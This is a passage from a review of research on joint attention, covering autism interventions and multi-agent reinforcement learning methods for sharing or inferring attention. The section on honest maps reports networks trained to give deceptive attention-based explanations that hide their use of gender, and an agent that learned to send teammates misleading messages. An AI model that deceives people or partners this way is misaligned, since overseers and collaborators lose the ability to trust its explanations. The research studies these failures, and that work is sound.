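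Not every programme has helped. *Effectiveness of Responsivity Intervention Strategies on Prelinguistic and Language Outcomes for Children*, a 2021 review that covers JASPER and similar approaches, includes two trials with average effects of −0.09 and −0.07 on outcomes that included joint attention.

According to *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language*, some programmes that taught joint attention also improved language, but only when the children's joint attention had improved. This would be expected if joint attention helps children learn words. However, although children were assigned to the training at random, those who made progress may have differed from those who did not. A child who was ready to learn, or who got on well with the therapist, might have improved in both joint attention and language for that reason.

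Fuller, Oliver and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of the Early Start Denver Model for Children with Autism*, found a different pattern in 12 studies of a broader early programme, with 640 children. Language and cognition each improved by about 0.41 standard deviations, but the programme had no significant effect on social communication. Language can apparently improve without a measurable change in social communication, so better language after joint attention training doesn't prove that joint attention caused it. Gains in joint attention may themselves have other causes. *Early intervention increases reactive joint attention in autistic preschoolers* attributes part of the improvement in responding to joint attention to better regulation of arousal, meaning how alert or excited a child is.

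Some psychologists also question whether autistic children lack joint attention to the extent that the tests suggest. Thorup, Nyström and colleagues (2021), in *What are you looking at?*, note that in several experiments autistic children followed gaze as much as other children did. An earlier review, described by Qaraqe and colleagues, found evidence of both intact and impaired joint attention. It found no study that had built its test around the child's own interests. Bohn and colleagues cite Nameera Akhtar and Morton Ann Gernsbacher, who point out that people can also share attention through touch, posture and voice. An autistic boy who leans against his father while they watch a train may be sharing attention with him, but he would get no credit for this on a test that requires him to look at his father's face.

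Training studies have the same problem. A child rewarded for looking at faces may score higher without sharing attention any more than before, and may find the looking unpleasant. Yu and Smith suggest that teaching children to look at faces and eyes may make joint attention harder to learn than teaching them to use hands and other cues. A better trial would let each child share attention in whatever way suited them, then test whether the child and a new partner coordinated better in a game such as the stag hunt.

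## Simulations in which agents are trained to match or share attention

Researchers can train one set of artificial agents with a reward for matching attention and another set without it, keep everything else the same, and see which set cooperates better. They can't raise two groups of children who differ only in how much attention they share with others. Lee and colleagues, who presented their method at a robotics workshop in 2021, believed they were the first to use joint attention to help artificial agents coordinate.

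### A reward for looking at the same thing

The agents moved around a small grid world and could see all of it. Each agent's attention map covered every square and depended on the agent's memory of the game so far, so its attention could shift as the game went on. During training, a program compared the agents' maps at every step and reduced every agent's reward when the maps differed.

To measure the difference, Lee and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which takes the average of two maps and works out how far each map is from it:

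JSD(A, B) = ½ D(A, M) + ½ D(B, M)

D(A, M) = Σ a × ln(a / m)

Here M is the average of maps A and B, a and m are the weights that A and M give to the same part of the scene, and Σ means adding up the results for all the parts. Suppose one agent's weights for a ball, a box and a lamp are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other's are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The average map is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, so for the first agent

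D = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.1) ≈ 0.46 − 0.15 + 0 = 0.31

The other agent's figure is the same, so the divergence is about 0.31 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical maps to ln 2, or about 0.69, for maps with no overlap.

Lee and colleagues counted each pair of agents twice, so these two agents would get a joint attention score of −0.62. The program multiplied this score by a weight before adding it to the reward. The weight started at 0, because the attention of untrained agents is mostly noise, and rose to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps. At full weight the two agents would lose about 0.006 per step, or 0.6 over 100 steps, which is less than they could earn by picking one berry in the stag hunt described below. The penalty was therefore small enough that an agent could look elsewhere for a while if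 that earned it more.

Agents can get the best possible score, 0, without attending to anything useful. Their maps are identical, and they lose nothing, if both put all their attention on the same patch of blank wall or both spread it evenly over the whole scene. Only the task reward encourages them to look at something useful.

Lee and colleagues expected matching attention to help because agents learning by trial and error rarely try the right joint move. Suppose two agents each attend to a stag a tenth of the time, and try to catch it half the time when attending to it and never otherwise, so that each tries in 1 step out of 20. If they attend to it independently, both try in 1 step out of 400. If they always attend to it at the same time, both try in 1 step out of 40, which gives them ten times as many chances to learn from the reward for a joint catch.

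### What matching attention achieved

Lee and colleagues tested the idea in three games that required coordination. In Meetup, three agents had to gather at the same landmark. In ColorGather, they had to collect coins of the same colour. In StagHunt, an agent earned a reward of 1 for picking a berry, while two agents earned 5 each if one stood next to a stag while the other caught it.

The most useful comparison is with agents that had the same attention network but no reward for matching. Lee and colleagues also trained agents without attention, and agents that used MADDPG, an established method in which a central network receives every agent's moves during training and estimates how well those moves will turn out. They trained five sets of agents with each method.

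The reward for matching attention clearly helped in Meetup and StagHunt. In StagHunt, agents trained by any other method only picked berries. In ColorGather the reward added nothing, apparently because there was no penalty for picking up the wrong coin, so agents could do well by taking the nearest coin. The attention network also accounts for some of the success, since it did better than MADDPG even without the reward.

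The StagHunt result fits the argument about trial and error better than the idea that joint attention creates trust. With a stag worth 5 and a berry worth 1, this is an easy stag hunt, in which a hunter should go for the stag even if the partner will probably not come. The other agents most likely failed because they hardly ever caught a stag by chance and so never learned what it was worth. Waiting for a partner also takes time away from picking berries, so it is hard to work out how much reward a hunter really gives up. Lee and colleagues didn't vary that amount, so their experiment can't show whether matching attention would still help if going alone earned a high reward.

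The best agents were also tested in modified versions of the games. In a world with only stags, the agents that had learned to match attention did far better than the rest. In a world without stags, they did worse than agents that had only ever picked berries.

A fourth game, TaskList, did not require cooperation. An agent had to complete six steps in a fixed order, from fetching a key to get through a door to walking to a goal. Lee and colleagues put two beginners in the same world as an agent that had already mastered the task. The beginners learned faster than they did alone, and faster still when they were rewarded for matching attention. This is probably because a beginner seldom completes a step by luck, but can learn what to look at next at every moment by comparing its attention map with the expert's. A parent gives similar help by getting a child to look at the right puzzle piece.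 However, the training program could read the expert's map directly, and a human teacher would have no such map to provide.

### Partners from another training run

Lee's agents always played with the partners they had trained with, which is called self-play. In cross-play, researchers pair agents from separate training runs. This comes closer to zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must coordinate with an unfamiliar partner without time to adapt first.

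*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains why the two tests can give such different results. Two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. Agents from another run will probably have settled on a different one, so a mixed pair matches only about one time in nine and earns 0.11 on average. With a stranger, it is better to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out.

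Hu and colleagues developed other-play, a training method that leads agents to this choice. In every practice game, each agent gets the levers in a new random order, so one agent's third lever may be its partner's seventh. A habit such as "always pull the third lever" then fails in training, and the agents learn to pull the lever with a reward of 0.9. The designer has to know beforehand which parts of the game can be swapped without changing it.

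In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and must cooperate using a few hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents trained by one of the leading methods averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. When Hu and colleagues added other-play by shuffling the colours of the cards, the cross-play average rose to 15.32 and the self-play average hardly changed.

Cross-play seems a fair test of other-play, at least in the cooperative game Yokai, even though both agents come from the same program and a real stranger's agent would not. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 11 working versions of an other-play program, which differed in technical details that independent engineers might choose differently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85.

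Other-play can't help when no option stands out. If all ten levers paid 1, agents trained with it would have to guess, while two people in the same room could coordinate by looking at each other and then at a lever.

### Letting a partner see the map

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026), Giulia Benintendi, Constantin Ruhdorfer and colleagues try to give agents something like this look. Their method, MATE, combines other-play with two further changes.

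Each agent receives its partner's attention map from the previous step. Other-play scrambles what each agent sees, so a program translates the map into the receiving agent's own layout. Attention to the partner's green card, for example, becomes attention to the same card in that layout.

MATE also ties attention to objects. A detector marks the objects that matter for the task, such as cards or apples, and a program adds up how much of an agent's attention falls on each. Attention to a blank wall isn't counted, so two agents can no longer do well by staring at one. Training then moves each agent's attention towards the objects its partner is about to attend to, with less weight on those the partner will reach later. Suppose the partner is looking mostly at a red card now and will switch to a blue one in three steps, and each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9. The red card gets a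 weight of 1 and the blue card gets 0.9³ = 0.729. Scaled to add up to one, these weights give the target shares of attention, 0.58 for red and 0.42 for blue.

This method is closer to joint attention than Lee's. The agents receive each other's attention maps, so they can respond to each other. But having the numbers in a partner's map may not amount to being aware of the partner's attention.

Benintendi and colleagues first tested MATE in a game with five cards. Two agents had seven steps to exchange attention maps, and then each privately picked a card. They got a reward of 1 if they picked the same card and 0 otherwise, so agents choosing at random would average 0.2. The second test was a foraging game in which two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples, and both agents were needed to collect each apple. The third was a cooking game in which only one agent could see the recipe. The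 table compares MATE with ordinary training.

| | Ordinary training, self-play | Ordinary training, cross-play | MATE, self-play | MATE, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Foraging | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Cooking | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

In the card game, agents with ordinary training settled on a habit, such as always picking green, that worked perfectly in self-play but failed when they were paired with an agent that always picked purple. Agents trained with other-play alone formed no such habits and had no other way to coordinate, so they scored at chance even in self-play. Lee's reward for matching attention gave perfect scores in self-play but chance scores in cross-play at every weight Benintendi and colleagues tried.

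The 2021 method could not have won this game, so its decisive defeat is weaker evidence against it than it looks. An agent that can't see anything its partner does can match the partner's attention only by habit, and Lee and colleagues never claimed that such habits would carry over to strangers. In their own games, agents could at least see where the others were going. The result shows only that a reward for matching attention doesn't by itself stop agents from relying on private habits.

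Benintendi and colleagues also removed each part of MATE in turn. Agents trained without other-play scored perfectly in self-play but only at chance in cross-play. Agents without the partner's map, or without the training on objects, performed at chance. Agents without the map still had a reason to attend to the same cards as their partner, but they couldn't see which cards those were. So in this game, parallel attention was useless, and agents needed access to each other's attention.

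However, the agents may not have needed to share attention specifically. The maps were the only thing that passed between them, and almost any message that indicated a card might have worked as well. Agents could point at cards during the seven steps, but their partners didn't see this. A useful test would be to show agents which card their partner last pointed at instead of the maps. If they still scored about 0.82, the benefit would come from having a channel with a clear meaning, and attention would just be a convenient source of messages.

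Foraging is a better test in this respect because the agents could see the whole field, including each other. MATE still did best in both self-play and cross-play. The attention maps suggest this is because MATE agents converged on the same apple, while agents trained with other-play alone each attended to the apples nearest to them and often didn't settle on one in time.

### A small lead in the kitchen

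Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) designed the cooking game in *OvercookedV2* because an older version, Overcooked, had turned out to be a poor test of coordination. Agents in the old game often failed with strangers simply because a stranger's habits put them in situations they hadn't practised. When Gessler and colleagues started practice games from a wide range of situations, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in one kitchen shrank from 61 points to 8. In the new game, one cook has to work out the recipe from the other's actions, such as carrying a particular ingredient to the pot.

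In this kitchen MATE scored 132.2 in cross-play, with a standard error of 3.0. The best rival, a version of ordinary training that encourages agents to keep their choices varied, scored 125.3 with a standard error of 14.4. MATE's lead of 6.9 points could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 14.4²), or about 14.7. Its lead over other-play alone is larger, at 15.4 points with a standard error of about 11.3, but is also inconclusive. MATE's small standard error does suggest that its results vary less from one pair to the next, which is useful to anyone who has to rely on such an agent.

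Benintendi and colleagues point out that MATE had little chance to help here. The agents shared only what both could see, to avoid leaking private information about the recipe. Their views overlapped in 262 of the 400 steps, and in those steps by an average of only 11 out of 50 squares.

Centring each agent's view on the agent itself made more difference than attention did, because it made it harder for agents to form habits tied to fixed places. After this change, Benintendi and colleagues got a cross-play score of 116.8 for other-play, compared with the 47 that Gessler and colleagues had reported in the same kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues also left out of their comparison the method of starting from varied situations, which had scored 112 in Gessler and colleagues' study, more than twice the score for other-play.

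Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) have since done better still with a very different approach. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, they asked large language models to write programs that play the game. Each model had up to two hours to write and improve a program that would work with unknown partners, but could test the program only by pairing it with a copy of itself. In the same kitchen, pairs of programs written by the same model in separate sessions scored between 174 and 197, depending on the model. Programs by different models also worked well together.

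The comparison is not direct, because the programs received the scene in a different form from MATE's agents. The models had also learned from much the same human writing, so they may have shared ideas about what a sensible cook does. Chirra and colleagues doubt that the models had memorised the game, because one of them couldn't name any of its six standard kitchens and still beat every earlier method. Whatever the explanation, agents evidently don't need a special reward for shared attention to cook with a stranger. But they may do something related to sharing attention, since Chirra and colleagues found that the programs track what the partner is doing and signal their own intentions.

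### Honest maps and common goals

MATE's agents can't send a false map, because the partner automatically receives the one the network has just used. But even an accurate map may be a poor guide to what the agent relies on, as in the earlier example of the lamp that had little weight but a large effect.

Training can make attention maps more misleading. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell from short biographies whether a doctor was a surgeon, using data in which the doctor's gender was a useful clue. They penalised the networks for attending to words such as "she" or "Mr". In a simple network, the share of attention on these words fell from 51 to 1 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 96 per cent. Without the gender words, accuracy would have been about 94 per cent, so the network was still using them. Some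 networks compensated for the smaller attention weights by representing the words with larger numbers. In a further study, people shown the altered maps wrongly concluded that gender made no difference.

Pruthi and colleagues set out to produce misleading attention maps. MATE's training doesn't encourage such maps, because both agents always get the same reward and neither gains by misleading the other. If one agent could get more reward by sending its partner to the wrong apple, the trial and error that taught it to share its attention could also teach it to look at apples it didn't want.

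In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team of agents to share what they saw while exploring a grid. They then replaced one with an agent rewarded only for its own results, which came at the others' expense. The other agents could no longer learn and kept using its messages as before. The new agent learned to send misleading messages and did much better than its teammates, although it was not rewarded for deceiving or harming them.

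MATE's results provide little evidence about the difficult version of the stag hunt. An agent in the card game or the foraging game has no safe option, because it earns nothing on its own. It only has to find out which card or apple its partner prefers, not decide whether to rely on the partner.

The method also requires an object detector, though only during training, and one is easy to provide for cards and apples. In an ordinary home, someone would have to decide in advance which of several hundred things a robot and its owner might need to attend to together. If they left out the gas tap, training would not specifically encourage the robot to follow its owner's attention to it.

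Benintendi and colleagues also have not tested MATE with people. A person has no attention map to send, so a robot would have to use an eye tracker or infer the person's attention from movements, and it would have to show its own attention in a form that people can read. Some evidence suggests that agents which do well in cross-play also do better with people. When 20 members of a board game club played Hanabi with two of Hu's agents, they averaged 15.75 points with the one trained by other-play and 9.15 with the one trained in ordinary self-play. But these agents communicated only through their moves, which people could already see and interpret.

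### Being predictable instead

*ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) helps agents coordinate without comparing or sending maps. The idea comes from swarms and flocks, in which animals seem to coordinate by anticipating what their neighbours will do. If two agents each want one of two goals, and one always goes to the goal nearer to it, the other can safely head for the remaining goal.

Each agent learns a model that predicts what it will observe next, and gets a higher reward the closer the prediction is:

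r = −(1/n) Σ ‖o′ − f(o, a)‖

Here o is the part of the scene that both the agent and a given neighbour can see, a is the agent's action, f(o, a) is the prediction and o′ is what the agent then observes. The bars denote the distance between prediction and observation, which the formula averages over n neighbours, counting the agent as one. Ideally f would be the neighbour's model, but the agent has no access to that and uses its own.

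Ma and colleagues describe this as a reward for doing what the neighbours expect, but the formula doesn't quite match that description. The prediction takes the agent's action as given, so if the agent turns away from the nearest goal, a good model will predict its new position just as accurately as if it had gone straight there. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what the other agents will do. The reward thus seems to favour situations that are easy to predict, not necessarily actions that others expected.

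The results in the cooperative games fit this reading. The table gives average scores and standard errors over five training runs. Curiosity is the opposite kind of reward, which agents get for reaching situations they predicted badly. In the self-prediction column, agents used only their own view, and in the last column they also considered what their neighbours could see.

| | No extra reward | Curiosity | ELIGN, self-prediction | ELIGN, with neighbours' views |
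|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar agents, three goals | 139 ± 14 | 134 ± 8 | 156 ± 5 | 141 ± 8 |
| Four agents, two fast and two slow | 284 ± 13 | 286 ± 10 | 292 ± 9 | 312 ± 11 |
| Six agents, three fast and three slow | 617 ± 25 | 703 ± 19 | 647 ± 23 | 639 ± 29 |

With three similar agents, taking the neighbours' views into account was hardly better than no extra reward. It worked best with four agents, but with six, curiosity did much better. Ma and colleagues suspect that predictions become unreliable when there are many agents of different speeds and sizes. When they made the predictions worse, the agents' scores also tended to fall. People who assume that everyone else sees and thinks as they do also predict others poorly.

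ELIGN has some practical advantages over MATE, since it needs no list of relevant objects and no channel for maps. It also helped agents work with unfamiliar partners. ELIGN agents from separate runs did better together, on average, than agents without an extra reward. But an agent can be predictable without anyone attending to it, so ELIGN doesn't give agents joint attention. Ma and colleagues also note that people may find a predictable agent hard to understand.

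They also adapted the reward for games with opponents by changing only the sign in the formula, so that agents earned more when an opponent's view of the scene was harder to predict. In a game where two agents had to reach a goal and keep two opponents away from it, the average score rose from 4.6 to 19.5, with standard errors of 3.3 and 5.1. This gain was clearer than any ELIGN produced in the cooperative games.

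## Simulations in which agents predict their own or a partner's attention

People can't send attention maps as MATE's agents do, so an agent that works with them has to infer what they are attending to from their behavior. According to one theory of the brain, the agent might get better at this by learning to predict its own attention.

### Attention schema theory

*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) proposes that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of attention, the attention schema. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano developed the theory to explain awareness. Graziano and Webb compare the attention schema to the body schema, the brain's rough model of the body's shape and position. Women who wore feathered hats learned to duck low enough for the feathers to clear a car door, because their body schema had come to include the hat. If the body schema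 is wrong about where an arm is, the person will miss when reaching with it.

The attention schema describes only what is useful for controlling attention, such as what the person is attending to and what is likely to follow. It leaves out the nerve cells and signals that produce attention, and Graziano and Webb think this omission is why people conclude that they have a mysterious inner awareness. The simulations below don't depend on this claim and can't confirm it.

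They test two other predictions. One is that an agent without an attention schema can still attend to things but has less control over its attention. The other is that a schema also helps an agent work out what others are attending to, because the brain uses the same machinery for both.

Evidence that people use the same brain mechanisms to model their own and others' attention is weak. Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021), in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, scanned 32 people's brains as they read short stories. In some, a character called Kevin walked into his closet and noticed a red tie, and in others he looked for it. Other versions replaced Kevin with "you". The researchers trained a program on brain activity during the "you" stories to distinguish noticing something from looking for it, then tested it on the stories about other people,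 and vice versa. It was right 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers ran this analysis only after finding no support for their original prediction that the brain would encode the two kinds of attention differently for oneself and for others. The stories also used the same verbs for "you" and for Kevin, so the program may have detected the meaning of the verbs rather than a shared way of modeling attention.

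### Keeping track of one's own attention

The prediction about control has better support, at least in simple simulations. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (2021), Wilterson and Graziano trained an agent to follow a falling ball through a field of random black dots and catch it with a paddle. The agent's attention was a small window that it could move to clear away the dots inside. Its attention schema was a separate display of the window's position. Agents that never had this display were worse at learning the task.

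Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent could develop a schema on its own. They replaced the display with a black square that the agent could move freely, but moving it did not affect the window. At each step, the agent gained half a point if the ball was inside the window and lost half a point if it wasn't. It then gained two points for catching the ball or lost two for missing it.

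With dots covering about half the field, the agent averaged 3.74 out of 4 for tracking the ball and 1.73 out of 2 for catching it. An agent trained without the square scored −0.39 and −0.84. The first agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its window. A separate network could locate the window 60 per cent of the time from the field of dots alone, and 81 per cent when it was also given the square. The square didn't follow the window exactly, but an agent whose square matched the window exactly did no better.

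The square was most useful when the noise was moderate. If black dots filled the whole field outside the window, the window was obvious and the agent hardly needed help to find it. A schema therefore seems to help when an agent would otherwise struggle to tell where its attention is. However, Piefke and colleagues had also removed the original agent's memory of earlier steps, so the square may have helped mainly by storing information between steps, and an agent with an ordinary memory might need it less.

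Neither of those experiments involved a partner. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) used cooperative games to compare a baseline agent with four versions that had a second network, each relating that network to the agent's attention differently. In the version closest to Graziano's theory, the second network learned to predict the result of the agent's attention and could switch off parts of that attention. This version did best at avoiding ghosts and at cleaning a maze with a partner, but Liu and colleagues describe its lead as "marginal" and their results as preliminary. They also measured only the agents' rewards, and an agent with better control of its own attention could avoid more ghosts without knowing anything about its partner's attention.

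### Easier to read

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested separately whether an attention schema makes a network better at judging attention and whether it makes the network's own attention easier to judge.

Farrell and colleagues first trained networks, the senders, to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some senders had a schema like the one in Liu's best agents, and 5 per cent of their training score depended on how well they predicted their own attention. The researchers recorded the senders' attention maps for each photograph and made a shuffled copy of each map. Other networks, the receivers, then had to learn to tell the real maps from the shuffled ones. The receivers had also been trained on photographs, but of different things. Only a receiver's final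 layers could change during the new task, so it had to build on what it had already learned.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with a schema** | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| **Sender without a schema** | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, and each figure is an average of 27 results. Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for the receiver. When the sender had no schema, giving the receiver one changed accuracy by less than 2 points. So the schema mainly made a network easier for others to read, although the theory had mostly led researchers to expect that it would make a network better at reading others.

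Farrell and colleagues think that learning to predict itself makes a network more regular. Suppose the network's attention to one part of a picture is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, with no pattern that the schema can find. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. Training can remove this error by making the attention steady instead of improving the prediction. Similarly, someone who often has to reread their own notes may start to write more neatly, which also helps others read them. Farrell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Premakumar and others, in which networks trained to predict their own internal activity became simpler.

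The result may have a less interesting explanation. The schema could switch off parts of a network's attention, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the attention maps after this step, so the maps contained extra zeros. If the zeros tended to form a regular pattern, shuffling would have broken it up, and a receiver could have learned to detect this without learning anything else about attention. Researchers could test this explanation by training networks that can switch off parts of their attention but don't learn to predict it.

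The task also required the receiver only to distinguish a real map from a shuffled one. It may be able to do this without being able to determine whether the sender was attending to the golf ball or to the lawn around it.

Networks with a schema are also more complex, which might make them better at learning any new task. Farrell and colleagues checked this by retraining networks to sort a different pair of categories, and found no significant difference between those with and without a schema. But with 27 networks of each kind, this test would more often than not have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. It also mainly checked the receivers, since they were the ones that had to learn a second task. Added complexity could have made the senders' attention more regular without improving how they sorted photographs. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) tests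 a different kind of schema in similar networks and reports that the schema helps them transfer what they have learned to new tasks. The benefits of a schema may therefore extend beyond tasks about attention.

### Colouring a picture together

Farrell and colleagues then tested whether a schema helps agents cooperate. Two agents coloured in a picture, each choosing some pixels on every turn without knowing what the other was about to choose. They could see which pixels each had coloured on earlier turns. Both received the same reward:

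R = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

Overlapping pixels are those that both agents chose on the same turn. If the agents colour 100 new pixels with an overlap of 10, each gets 50 / 18, or about 2.8. With an overlap of 20, each gets 50 / 35, or about 1.4. They therefore do best if each can predict where the other will colour and choose somewhere else.

| | Average reward | Average overlap |
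|---|---|---|
| Both agents had a schema | 2.04 | 54.5 pixels |
| One agent had a schema | 1.91 | 54.9 pixels |
| Neither agent had a schema | 1.76 | 57.8 pixels |

Pairs in which both agents had a schema earned about 16 per cent more than pairs in which neither did. These averages cover all of training, so part of the difference may come from faster learning. Giving only one agent a schema achieved almost all of the reduction in overlap.

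In the mixed pairs, the agent with the schema learned to colour only a few pixels per turn, while the partner without one came to colour more. Farrell and colleagues think the partner could predict the schema agent well enough to colour freely, while the schema agent could not predict its partner as well and held back to avoid overlap. This fits their finding that a schema mainly helps others read the agent that has it.

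But the pair could also have settled on this arrangement without much prediction, because if one agent colours very little, its partner can colour a lot without overlapping it much. When both agents had a schema, both started to choose more pixels later in training, so having one doesn't always make an agent hold back. Farrell and colleagues used the number of pixels the agents coloured to infer how predictable they were, but this could be tested directly by training a third network to predict each agent's next choice.

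The agents in this game didn't have joint attention. Neither had direct information about what the other was attending to, and they did best by choosing different parts of the picture. Cooperation often requires partners to divide their attention, as when one person watches the road and the other reads the map. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* suggests extending MATE to cases where agents should attend to different things.

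Farrell and colleagues point out that being easy to read is probably a disadvantage when agents compete, though people who supervise an agent may welcome it.

### Inferring a teammate's attention

Farrell's receivers got the attention maps directly. Long, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Attention Agents for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents to infer a teammate's attention. In Spread, one of their games, three agents try to occupy three landmarks, and each earns 5 points for every step it spends on one. The training has three phases:

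1. The agent learns to play with an attention map whose weights show how much it attends to each possible goal, such as a landmark. The program saves these weights together with what the agent observed.
2. A second network, the inference network, learns to work backwards from the agent's observations and past actions to its attention weights. It learns only from the agent's own data.
3. The agent applies the inference network to each teammate, as if it were in the teammate's place, and learns to adjust its own attention accordingly.

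Suppose an agent puts attention weights of 0.6 on the nearest landmark and 0.4 on a farther one, and it infers that a teammate has put 0.9 on the nearest. It might then change its weights to 0.2 and 0.8 and head for the farther one. At the start of the third phase, the inferred weights have no influence, so the agent begins with the behaviour it has learned.

This is close to Graziano's idea that an agent can also use a model of its own attention to understand others. However, the agents don't have joint attention by the definition used here, because they monitor a teammate's attention but don't work out whether the teammate is aware of theirs.

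Long and colleagues tested the agents in random teams drawn from a pool trained by several methods, so they often played with unfamiliar partners. In Navigation, two fast agents and a slow one had to reach three landmarks and shared the reward equally. In the other three games, three wolves chased three sheep. The sheep in Grassland could also earn points by collecting grass. In Tag, all the wolves earned points whenever one caught a sheep. The table gives average scores.

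| | Ordinary training (MAPPO) | Goal prediction | Attention without inference | Attention with inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 31.8 | 49.0 | 283.9 | 404.1 |
| Navigation | 251.1 | 249.4 | 328.2 | 498.0 |
| Adversary, wolves | 48.8 | 61.6 | 107.9 | 110.2 |
| Adversary, sheep | −114.0 | −86.2 | −23.2 | −16.9 |
| Grassland, wolves | 27.9 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 101.2 |
| Grassland, sheep | −84.5 | −61.6 | −10.0 | 28.6 |
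| Tag, wolves | 42.2 | 53.0 | 67.6 | 109.8 |
| Tag, sheep | −93.5 | −56.7 | −11.7 | −6.0 |

In Spread, most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the attention network itself. Inferring teammates' attention added another 42 per cent there, 52 per cent in Navigation and 62 per cent for the wolves in Tag. It added only 2 per cent for the wolves in Adversary, where each wolf earned points only for its own catches. The biggest gains for agents with positive scores came in games where teammates shared rewards or had to avoid going to the same place. In another test of Spread, with four agents instead of three, the gain was only 6 per cent.

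The method also relies on a good view of the scene. When agents could see only a quarter of the way across the playing area, their score in Spread dropped from 404 to 59, just above the 53 scored by agents with ordinary training. With a somewhat wider view, the Grassland sheep did much worse with inference than without it.

The method also raised scores in the competitive games, for both wolves and sheep. It lets an agent infer the attention only of teammates of its own type, so a wolf can infer what the other wolves are attending to, but not what the sheep are. The wolves presumably caught more sheep because they hunted better as a team. Even if an agent uses its understanding of attention only to cooperate, it can leave outsiders worse off.

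Inferring attention may not have caused these gains, because the agents that did so also received their teammates' past actions and observations, while agents without inference did not. The inferred weights can't add information to these inputs, although they may put it in a more useful form. A shared attention map like MATE's, or a person's gaze, can provide new information, because two people in the same place may look at different things. Researchers could test whether inference matters by giving the same actions and observations to an agent with an attention network but no inference.

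Long and colleagues report that the inference network identified another agent's most attended goal with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. They tested it on agents with the same kind of attention network, whose attention weights provided the correct answers. Agents with ordinary training have no such weights to check the inferences against. Researchers could use an eye tracker to check inferences about people.

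### Five people at a keyboard

Long and colleagues also had five people aged 21 to 28 play three of the games with the agents in exchange for free food. In each of five roles, they played five rounds with each kind of agent as a teammate, without knowing which kind it was. Any opponents were agents with ordinary training.

| | Ordinary training | Attention without inference | Attention with inference | People |
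|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 16.8 | 272.0 | 332.3 | 115.9 |
| Adversary, wolves | 81.5 | 197.4 | 286.9 | 188.4 |
| Adversary, sheep | −48.8 | −8.0 | −0.8 | −15.3 |
| Grassland, wolves | 49.3 | 197.9 | 185.7 | 132.9 |
| Grassland, sheep | −20.8 | 9.8 | 20.3 | −30.5 |

Agents that inferred attention scored highest in every role except the Grassland wolf, and Long and colleagues conclude that these agents cooperate better with people. But apart from the last column, these are the agents' own scores, and in Spread an agent could raise its score by reaching the best landmark before the person does. The people's scores are given only as one average for each role, across all kinds of teammate, so we can't tell whether people did better with agents that inferred attention. Separate averages for each kind of teammate would help answer that, though five participants would still be very few.

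The inference network had learned only from an agent's own behaviour, and people using arrow keys probably move differently. The network could still help if people and agents both tend to head straight for their goals. That assumption is reasonable in a game about landmarks, but less so in a kitchen, where a person may walk towards the fridge while thinking about the oven.

### Inferring goals and beliefs instead

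Other methods infer what a partner wants or believes. Long's results include one called goal prediction, adapted from an earlier method that also used communication. It scored 49 in Spread, against 404 for attention inference. The comparison is unfair, though, because the goal-prediction agents lacked the attention network, which raised scores a great deal even without inference. Attention and goals are also hard to tell apart in these games. If an agent infers that its teammate is attending mostly to the left-hand landmark, it has more or less inferred that the teammate is going there.

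Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built an agent that keeps its own beliefs separate from what it thinks its partner believes. It uses the partner's presumed beliefs to predict what the partner is likely to do, then plans its own moves accordingly. They tested it on a grid of nine squares with a partner that didn't model others' beliefs in this way.

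In one task, the two agents had to swap corners. The shortest route for both went through the middle square, and if they met there they got stuck permanently. When both agents were ordinary, they collided. The new agent predicted that its partner would go through the middle and went around that square. In the other task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner. When both were ordinary, they went for the same apple and one got nothing. The new agent left that apple to its partner and found another elsewhere.

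Neither task really needed the agent's ability to represent beliefs that differ from its own. The agents started with the same knowledge of the apples, and in the first task they could see everything that mattered. An agent that only predicted where its partner was heading could have done as well. The agent also didn't need to care about its partner, since avoiding a collision and looking for another apple were both in its own interest. Pitliya and colleagues also told the agent its partner's goals, and they didn't report averages over repeated runs.

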